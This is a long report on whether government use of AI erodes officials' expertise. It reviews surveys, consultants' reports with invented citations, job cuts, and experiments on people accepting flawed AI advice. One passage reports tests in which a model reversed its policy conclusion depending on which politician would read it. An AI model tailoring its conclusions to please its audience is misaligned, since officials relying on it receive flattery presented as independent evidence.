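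This suggests that most managers had not handed much analysis to AI by late 2025. But "document and information processing" could include both filing and reviewing the evidence on hospital payments. People may also call a use basic because it is easy, even if it replaces work they once learned from.

According to the Fabian Society's *Back civil servants to ‘rewire Whitehall’, report urges*, 79% of respondents were at least slightly concerned about AI in their organisation, but only 3% gave examples of things that had gone wrong. The think tank, which ran the survey with a union's support, attributes the concern more to poor communication and consultation than to widespread harm. That may be true of mistakes people notice, but officials who were slowly losing a skill would have no incident to report.

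Surveys elsewhere also found frequent use. The Irish Times' *Use of artificial intelligence among senior civil servants ‘increasingly common’* (2026) reports that almost half of senior Irish civil servants in a union survey used AI at least weekly, and just over a quarter daily. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a survey of 130 Scottish public sector staff who used AI regularly but rated their trust in it at 4.5 out of 10 on average. If staff act on this distrust, they will check the output, which gives them some practice in using their own expertise. However, the survey was too small to represent Scotland's public services, and a low trust rating does not prove that anyone checked.

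### When officials and ministers ask AI for ideas

Interviews with Australian officials give a better view of policy work because they describe what people asked AI for. For *The future of Generative AI in policy work*, Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior public servants from 22 federal, state and territory bodies between November 2024 and January 2025. Some used AI for minutes and filing. Others used it to summarise consultation replies, alongside manual methods, or to collect past statements by ministers and parties on an issue.

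A few uses came close to asking AI for a recommendation. Officials had Copilot write the first draft of a policy brief, or asked Copilot or ChatGPT for a preliminary view of an issue, its risks and possible solutions. The official still chooses among the options, but the model started the list. If the list includes payment per treatment but not a larger budget for training nurses, nobody may think to add the training budget. One interviewee worried that people would let a model override their own expertise because "maybe it knows something that I don't".

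Using AI for clerical work could also reduce what junior staff learn. Hart and colleagues report from their interviews that experienced staff were using AI to produce minutes and first drafts, work that juniors had often done. A junior who takes minutes hears senior people argue about a policy, and may learn more from that than from writing the minutes. However, the researchers did not measure what juniors learned before or after this change. They also recruited people who knew about AI in government, partly through referrals, so the interviews can't show how common any of these uses were.

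Some officials used tools that their agencies had not authorised or had even banned. One paid for a ChatGPT subscription and used it for work on a personal iPad. Others complained that approved tools such as Copilot were less capable than public ones. Official records therefore undercount AI use, and they may miss the most important uses, because officials have more reason to turn to a stronger tool for a hard question than for transcribing a meeting.

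Ministers' use is even harder to trace. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spent an hour or two a day with a chatbot, asking it to structure his thoughts and add two or three ideas. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. The British government released seven questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. It refused later requests for more prompts, calling them "vexatious".

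These anecdotes are among the clearest evidence that people in power ask AI for policy ideas, but they do not show that departments did less analysis as a result. Without AI, Wildberger might have had the same conversation with an adviser, or not had it at all.

AlgorithmWatch also tested how models respond to prompts an official might write. In one case, the prompt asked which policy the evidence most strongly supported and named a politician who would receive the answer. Replacing a centre-left politician with a centre-right one reversed the model's conclusion. This did not happen in every case, and the group did not try to measure how often it did. But a minister's staff could easily mistake such an answer for independent support, especially since some guidance advises officials to tell the model whom they are briefing.

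### Federal agencies in the United States

The US government publishes inventories of its agencies' AI projects, or "use cases". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* uses the inventories from 2023 to 2025 and notes that three successive administrations have made adoption a priority. At the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines can be sold, the number of use cases rose by 148% in a year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS*.

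Such counts are weak evidence of dependence, because a use case may be a tool that one clerk opens twice a year or one that every scientist uses daily. Many of those at the health agencies were also not yet in operation. New Zealand's figures have the same weakness. The Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* counted 545 use cases in 2026, twice as many as in its previous survey, although fewer organisations had replied.

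McKay (2026), in *FDA Leaders Outline How AI Is Shaping The Agency's Work*, reports that staff at the FDA, the American drug regulator, use AI to redact records before release, summarise documents and evaluate scientific literature. Redaction is clerical, but evaluating the literature is an important part of deciding whether a drug works. The FDA has also given all its employees "agentic" AI, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks. Gizmodo's *After Slashing Thousands of Jobs, Trump's FDA Wants to Use AI* describes a senior official's plan to speed up drug approvals by having AI do work that people used to do. If reviewers start reading summaries instead of the trials themselves, the FDA would be one of the first places to look for deskilling.

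In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations for staff to review. Drafting a safety rule involves many small choices about whom it covers and what counts as compliance, so a reviewer who only corrects the text may approve policy choices without noticing them.

The most dramatic claim is that a chatbot supplied the formula for the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced many of the rates. They found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, along with warnings that it was simplistic and risky. AlgorithmWatch calls the example "admittedly unprovable". The formula is simple enough for officials to have thought of it themselves, and an administration that wanted high tariffs may have cared little where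 the numbers came from.

### Consultants' reports with invented sources

Governments can also receive AI-written analysis without asking for it when their consultants use AI. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, describes two reports by the consultancy Deloitte. One, for the Australian government, contained fake citations and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte admitted using a language model and refunded part of its fee. The government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, paid C$1.6 million for the other, a health workforce plan that also cited sources that did not exist.

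Outsiders found the errors after the governments had accepted and published the reports. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found those in the Australian report, and The Independent, a local news outlet, found those in the Canadian plan.

Both governments therefore accepted bad work that they had the right to refuse. But anyone with a search engine can discover that a book does not exist, so the cases do not prove that officials had lost the skill to judge the reports. As with the Nimrod safety case, the simpler explanation is that nobody checked. Expertise might still have helped officials notice the problem. Rudge became suspicious partly because one of the books seemed an unlikely book for its supposed author to write, and an official who had worked in the same field might have reacted the same way.

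Invented sources are also the easiest errors to prove. A workforce plan could cite only real studies and still overestimate how many nurses the province could recruit, and checking the citations wouldn't reveal the mistake. Such errors rarely make the news, so the two Deloitte cases can't show how often governments accept flawed analysis from AI.

### Staff cuts that ministers link to AI

Some governments have used AI to justify employing fewer people. In March 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that officials should not spend substantive time on tasks that AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. In the same week Kyle said that the number of civil servants "will go down". Monge (2026), in *Government is a messy job*, points out that the first statement is about tasks and the second about jobs. If AI does a third of the work of a department's economists, the department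 can keep them all and get more analysis, or dismiss a third of them and get the same amount from people who do less of it themselves.

New Zealand announced the largest plan in May 2026. Finance minister Nicola Willis said the government would remove about 8,700 public service posts by mid-2029, or 14% of the total, leaving 55,000. The plan would save NZ$2.4 billion and exempt teachers, doctors and the military. According to Newsday, Willis called the existing number of staff unaffordable. She also said agencies would have to adopt AI faster, and Global Government Forum's *New Zealand government announces plan to cut nearly 9,000 public service jobs* (2026) quotes her on the "dangerously slow take up of digital and AI technologies". Prime minister Christopher Luxon said technology could save money on, for example, duplicated computer services and payment processing.

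Opposition leader Chris Hipkins replied that the government could not lose so many people without reducing front-line services, and a union spokesperson called the plan "an act of willful destruction". The larger budget cuts, of 5% a year for two years, depended on the government winning the November 2026 election.

Neither side was arguing mainly about policy advice. Only 5.7% of New Zealand's public servants are policy analysts, according to *The push for a smaller public service* (Allen, Boston and Macaulay). That is about 3,600 people, so if the cuts fell evenly, about 500 of the 8,700 posts cut would be theirs. The number could be lower if ministers concentrate on back offices, as Luxon's examples suggest, or higher if they look for savings in the merger of the ministries for the environment, housing and transport.

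Losing even 500 posts could matter in a small country. A ministry with twenty analysts would lose about three, and one of them might be the only person who understands how hospitals record their patients. Jonathan Boston, who gave the warning about contract managers in 1994, is one of the critics. Allen and colleagues argue that restructuring destroys institutional memory, while the government's cuts to consultant spending also remove outside expertise. They think the government might end up dependent on AI vendors instead, but do not report that this has happened.

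New Zealand has capped public service jobs before. The previous Labour government revoked that cap in 2018, saying that agencies had avoided it by hiring contractors and consultants, much as Australian departments did. The new target will help test whether AI can do the work of the people who leave. If it can, agencies should be able to meet the target without buying more outside help.

According to *Technology cannot replace trust* (Newman, 2026), Britain's Department for Business and Trade is sharply cutting the number of international trade advisers, who help small firms to export, and presents the change as part of a move to digital and AI-enabled services. Newman, a union officer who once did the job, argues that firms valued advisers who knew their business and that a chatbot cannot replace such advisers. Newman also reports that many union members fear the department is using technology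 as a cover for cuts.

The advisers do not write policy, so their departure is weak evidence that the department is losing analytical skill. But firms tell them which rules and delays prevent exports. Policy officials may find it harder to judge an export proposal from a consultant or an AI model if none of their colleagues has recently spoken to an exporter.

### The comparison that the trials did not make

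The trials measured satisfaction, time and sometimes accuracy, but not how well officials worked without AI before they received it and again afterwards. The trade department gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff, so it could have tested them without AI and compared them with staff who missed out in the same draw. Volunteers' enthusiasm could not have explained a difference between those two groups. The department instead drew its comparison group from colleagues the licence holders had named.

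Three months would have been too short to measure a loss of skill in any case. Under the skill equation used earlier, an official who stopped doing four-fifths of their analysis would lose only about 2% of their skill in that time. The department would have had to withhold the tool from one group for several years, which became harder once officials could use a free chatbot at work or at home.

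## Experiments on whether officials can judge AI advice

An experimenter who knows which pieces of advice are wrong can measure how much more often people reject wrong advice than right advice. The number of wrong pieces rejected means little on its own, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error but also lose all the good advice.

Few experiments have tested whether government staff can judge AI advice. Two recent trials in public bodies mainly measured the quality of the finished work, so they give indirect evidence about whether staff noticed the AI's mistakes. Experiments with doctors and army cadets tested this more directly, but their tasks were further from policy work.

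### Documents and data at a central bank

*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland, which regulates banks and insurers. Staff chose either a document task or a data task and took a short test without AI. The researchers then randomly selected some staff in each group to receive a tool built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

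In the document task, staff answered twelve questions about an insurer's solvency report, a long document on its finances and management. Graders scored each answer from 0 to 4 without knowing who had used AI. In the data task, staff had to find forty figures in an insurance dataset. Those without AI worked from an Excel file.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: average quality (0 to 4) | 1.89 | 2.21 | 17% better |
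| Documents: minutes taken | 50 | 33 | 34% faster |
| Data: correct figures out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 | 12% worse |
| Data: minutes taken | 32.5 | 33.5 | not significant |

AI helped most with document questions whose answer was in one part of the report. When asked whether the report set out the responsibilities of the board and its committees, staff with AI averaged 2.56 and those without it 1.14. Part of that gap came from the marking, since a quarter of the staff without AI answered with little more than "yes" or "no", and graders gave such answers 0 or 1. Of the twelve questions, the closest to policy analysis asked staff to describe the insurer's business model, which meant combining information from across the report. AI users did worse on that question, scoring 1.1 against 1.93 for the others.

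In the data task, staff scored better when their prompts stayed close to the original wording of the question. Some asked the tool whether the insurer's capital requirement had changed, when the question was about its capital requirement *ratio*, and got a wrong answer. The task had attracted people who were good with data, so those without AI got 91% of the figures right, which left little room for the tool to improve scores.

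The researchers did not ask participants which answers they doubted, so the trial can't show directly whether they could tell good output from bad. The scores suggest that many could not. In the data task, AI users who had earned full marks on the first, unaided test, and so could find such figures themselves, got only 84% of the figures right with the tool. That is below the average for everyone working without AI, including people who had done worse on the first test. However, the first test was easy, and 49 of the 67 people who took it got everything right.

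After the trial, 51 participants answered a survey. Two-thirds of those who had used the tool called it effective or very effective. A third had submitted its answers unchanged, and half had combined them with their own knowledge. Some were unsure whether to trust its answers, but general doubt does little to protect a department unless staff can tell which answers to doubt.

### Satisfied adjudicators in Colorado

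For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool with the Colorado agency that handles unemployment benefits. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions before deciding the claim. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions. Eight adjudicators worked on past claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and produced 788 drafts. The agency's quality assurance team then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing which ones the adjudicators had written with the tool.

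All eight adjudicators rated the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But only half thought it had saved them time, and the average saving was four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. The reviewers showed no clear preference for the drafts written with it. The adjudicators may have liked the tool because it made a tedious job easier, which is a real benefit but different from saving time or improving the drafts. The same could be true of the British officials who did not want to give up Copilot.

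An agency that compared the AI drafts only with its old files would have credited the tool with an improvement that its staff could also make alone. Reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the original in 31%. They also preferred what adjudicators wrote without AI in the trial to the original questions, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been better than average, had more time than usual, or taken more care because researchers were watching.

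Magesh and colleagues found no sign that adjudicators relied too much on the tool. The adjudicators used its draft unchanged 22% of the time and almost never discarded it, and reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the tool's drafts. This shows that experienced staff can improve AI drafts, but not how often they catch errors, because the researchers planted none and an adjudicator who sent a draft unchanged may have been right to do so.

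Two adjudicators said the tool often found topics they would have missed. Their questions had been weaker than their colleagues' but were as good when they used the tool. If this is true of more than two people, the staff who benefit most from AI would also be the least able to judge its advice.

### Advice that fits what people already believe

In earlier experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) asked participants to assess teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance along with evidence that contradicted it, and were told that the prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

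A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence". The first two experiments tested members of the public. In a third, with Dutch civil servants, the researchers again found no automation bias, and no selective adherence either. They ran it shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had contributed to discrimination by the tax authorities. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem, in which case the result may not last.

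The Dutch results are the best evidence that officials do not simply defer to machines. But they predate the wide use of language models, and a short prediction about a teacher is easier to disregard than a well-argued paper.

Another Dutch experiment, *‘Just like I thought’*, gave police officers recommendations from a mock system for predicting crime. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations made no difference. This habit catches only errors that clash with an officer's experience. A health economist who already favoured payment per treatment might therefore miss errors in an AI model's case for it.

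*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges often override algorithms in real cases and that algorithmic advice has only modest effects in the laboratory. In one laboratory study, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. But frequent overriding does not show that judges catch errors. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), whose work the review covers, found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's sentencing advice. Some of those departures may have corrected mistakes, but it is hard to see why a defendant's race would indicate where an algorithm went wrong.

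### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The most direct evidence comes from medicine, where experimenters can insert errors into AI advice and test how doctors respond. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors diagnosed fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted them.

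Doctors given error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors scored 14 percentage points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Their training in AI had not made them immune to bad advice. Because both groups had access to ChatGPT, the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The study had no third group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

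The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that compared experts with novices. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Twelve of the other forty were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
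|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. But when the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to reach the correct answer. This strongly supports the third link in the erosion argument, that people with less skill are worse at judging the work they receive.

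It also lowers expectations of the experts. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, practised officials caught 80% of flawed recommendations, but the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of such cases right. If officials are similar, departments were never as well protected as proponents of the erosion argument tend to suppose, so they have less protection to lose.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller study with a similar result, tested 20 trainee radiologists on written cases. The odds of falling for a misleading estimate were about 91% lower among those further along in their training. If half of the junior trainees fell for one, about 8% of the senior trainees would. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller.

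People who follow bad advice may also feel just as confident as those who follow good advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the tool suggested it, and 40% of the time when the tool was wrong. Their confidence did not vary with the tool's accuracy, so asking them how certain they were would have given a minister little help in deciding which diagnoses to question.

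### The effect of a convincing citation

Many AI tools now link their answers to sources, which should make the answers easier to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered a question alone, saw the tool's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

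The tool's advice raised doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors who had been wrong adopted the tool's correct answer 64% of the time, and those who had been right kept their answer against the tool's wrong one 65% of the time, so they were exercising some judgement.

When the tool was wrong, doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the cited sources supported the tool's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The study did not assign these impressions at random, and doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support in the sources. Trusting answers that seemed to be supported was a sensible rule, although it misled doctors in these cases. The tool was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought a source supported its answer, compared with 66% of the others.

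A government that required every AI-written paper to link to its sources would therefore catch fabrications like those in the Deloitte reports more easily, but it might also find the remaining errors harder to reject. For example, a real study of hospital payments in a country with plenty of nurses could make the forecast in the hospital example look well supported.

### Refusing good advice as well as bad

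If an experiment counts only the errors people catch, people who stubbornly keep their first answer can look like experts. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

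Kahn and colleagues looked at every trial in the easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer. Cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of those trials, and the public did so in 9%. But cadets also rejected a correct recommendation in 44% of the trials, and the public in 45%. Since the AI was wrong in some of these trials, people must have rejected an even larger share of its correct recommendations.

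The cadets therefore did better than the public without being more willing to accept good advice. They had some reason to trust themselves, because they had identified 77% of aircraft correctly during practice, while the public had identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in more than their training, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

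An official without a better answer can still reject AI advice by saying that the evidence is too weak to decide, but AI advice seems to make people less willing to do that. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 876 non-specialists in which showing AI advice cut the rate at which participants withheld judgement by 33 percentage points. Their accuracy fell by 20 points. Raising the stakes reduced the loss of accuracy to 13 points but did not make participants more willing to admit that they did not know.

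This may matter as much to a ministry as factual errors. The economists in the hospital example might not have known the right payment formula either, but they could have told the minister that nobody yet knew whether the plan would shorten waits.

### Errors that leave no trace

Most of these experiments tested visible errors, such as a wrong diagnosis. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, contrasts such errors with errors of omission, such as a brief that omits the precedent governing the case. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but nothing in a brief points to a missing precedent. According to the paper, the only way to find such an omission is to redo the work.

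Someone who knows the field may notice an omission at once, as a hospital economist might notice that nurses are missing. A reader without that background usually won't, so in-house expertise probably matters more for catching omissions than the experiments on visible errors suggest.

Even errors that are easy to spot get through when nobody checks for them. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number was growing each year. Some came from people without lawyers, who may not have had access to a legal database, but others came from lawyers, who had good reason to check.

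Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking. GPT-5, a 2025 model, did best, finding 84% of the errors the researchers had inserted into legal briefs, but its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Later models will probably do better, and a ministry could use them to remove invented sources. It would still need someone to decide which of the other warnings mattered.

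### How far the results apply to policy advice

None of these experiments tested whether policy officials could find a serious flaw in a policy paper. The tasks were short, and in the aircraft experiment each picture stayed on the screen for ten seconds at most. Officials may have days to check a paper, and can telephone a hospital or ask a colleague. In this respect, the experiments may understate how well officials can judge AI advice.

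In other ways, the experiments may overstate how well officials can judge AI advice. The dermatology doctors and the cadets committed themselves to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an official who opens a finished draft often has nothing to compare it with. Errors were also common in several of the experiments, at twelve in forty for the mammograms. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people miss more errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officials could likewise miss more of the errors made by a language model that is nearly always right.

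Policy choices also lack a correct answer. A mammogram has a correct category, but two competent economists may disagree about whether shorter waits in cities justify longer journeys for rural patients, and an experimenter cannot mark either of them wrong. Experimenters could still test officials by planting errors in the parts of a policy paper that do have right answers, such as its arithmetic and its account of other studies.

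The comparisons between experts and novices have another weakness as evidence about erosion, because they involve different people, whereas the argument concerns the same staff before and after they come to rely on AI. Experienced radiologists may resist bad advice partly because they are older or more confident, so the comparisons do not show that a radiologist who stopped practising would become as susceptible to it as a novice.

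In *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, de Silva et al. (2026) plan a trial in Sri Lanka that will at least involve the right people, officials who draft or review policy documents. The researchers will give 30 officials an AI tool that searches and summarises government papers and evaluation reports, and compare them with 30 who do not have it. Access was due to start in September 2026 and last about a year. They will measure attitudes to evidence and to AI with a 28-item questionnaire, ask officials about their own practice, and examine how policy documents use research.

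These measures could show whether AI leads officials to cite more evidence, but not whether officials can tell when AI has misread or omitted evidence. Giving each official a flawed briefing at the end of the year could test that. With only one briefing each and groups of 30, though, the test would reliably detect only a large gap, such as 80% of one group catching the flaw and 45% of the other. Using several briefings per official would make the test more sensitive.

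## Studies of skill loss among people who work with AI

Decades before language models existed, engineers were asking whether people lose a skill when they hand it to a machine. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator steps in when something goes wrong. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching the computer may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet the operator takes over only when something unusual is happening, and that takes more skill than running the plant normally.

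The first operators of automated plants had run them by hand and still drew on that experience. Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack it. Classroom teaching could not replace it, because people understand and remember this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results.

Checking the computer is no easier than taking over from it. A firm installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. Having operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely get real practice.

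Bainbridge's essay is mainly an argument and does not measure how quickly anyone's skill declined. Policy officials also have more time for checking than plant operators do. But no alarm warns them of a bad forecast of hospital waiting times, as one can warn operators of a failing plant.

### Doctors who worked without AI again

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations.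 In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI.

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected risks of AI, treats this as proof that AI made the doctors worse, and notes that the examinations were randomised. But the randomisation only decided which examinations used AI once the centres had it. The main comparison is between two periods, with no group of doctors who never used AI. The study is therefore observational, and anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall.

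Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the freed capacity to see people from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have been tired or short of time. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The fall remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways.

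Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become worse at finding them and the AI only partly made up for it. About two-thirds of the shortfall came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. That drop may partly reflect chance, since unusually high rates often fall back. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes as hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss.

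Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months. Under the hypothetical skill equation used earlier, even someone who stopped practising altogether would lose less than 3% of their skill in that time, whereas the Polish detection rate fell by a fifth. The doctors may instead have changed their habits. Someone used to seeing a box around each growth may look less carefully when the boxes are missing. This would be just as bad for patients, but a reminder might correct it, while restoring a lost skill takes practice.

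A larger study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

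| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian figures make it unlikely that experienced doctors suffered a lasting decline as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm may therefore disappear once people work without the tool for a while. If so, a ministry that uses AI every day is more like the Polish centres.

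The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. For the inexperienced doctors, an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning during that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

### People who learn with AI

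The experienced doctors risked losing skills they already had, whereas recruits risk not learning skills in the first place. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that skill loss is relatively easy to detect, because a person's earlier results show what has been lost. Missed learning is harder to detect in recruits because they have no earlier results for comparison.

Trainee doctors may learn from AI that points out possible abnormalities. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, the result depends on only six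 doctors, and one unusually careful trainee could account for much of the gap.

A chatbot that supplies the answer may teach less than medical software that highlights a growth. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with their textbooks and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions. They then took an exam without AI.

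Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group in practice but 17% worse in the exam, according to the summary in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026). Those who received hints did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. The hints therefore largely avoided the harm but did not clearly improve what pupils could do alone. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both AI groups were well ahead.

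Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after 10 to 15 minutes. In the better controlled of their two experiments with fractions, 585 people worked through a series of problems, about half of them with GPT-5. After losing access to the AI, its users solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. However, people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with. Adults are also unlikely to forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so the result probably has more to do with less effort or less practice just beforehand than with the loss of an established skill.

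Experienced staff can also learn less when they use AI for work that is new to them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' coding experience, to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 15% of the available marks, though the paper gives 17%). The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. But all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

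In other trials, AI improved what people could later do alone. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 students an AI assistant to study with. Fan reports that these students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and that most of the gain remained a week later. Lira (2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI wrote better ones on their own the next day than people who had practised without it. In a second experiment, people who only read a letter written by AI improved just as much. They may have learned from seeing a good example, as a junior official might learn from reading a good policy paper.

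The participants most like policy analysts were almost 1,000 staff of the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, who attempted data science tasks. They did better with AI, but Shen and Tamkin report that the improvement did not last once they no longer had access to AI. The researchers who ran the trial compared AI to an "exoskeleton". Most of the consultants had never had data science skills to lose, and they did not gain any by using AI.

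How people use AI may explain much of the difference between these results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for help more often when it cost them less. Their later performance depended more on how much reasoning they had done themselves than on how often they had asked for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that encouraged people to think about what they were handing over to AI. The feedback brought participants' unaided scores close to those of people who had never used AI, but did not raise them further.

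These studies do not show what AI is doing to skills across a whole profession. Fan points out that the trials are small and specific, while the companies that record millions of AI conversations do not test what their users can do alone. An online learning platform with built-in tests is a partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, students there spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and they did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered but better on unsupervised ones. Other changes may have contributed, but the example shows how unsupervised test scores can rise while people learn less.

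### The Institute for Government's paradox

In early 2025, Jordan Urban of the Institute for Government described a paradox in which AI could make officials' expertise more valuable while taking over the tasks that used to build it. Expertise becomes more valuable because someone has to correct the model's drafts and add information it lacks.

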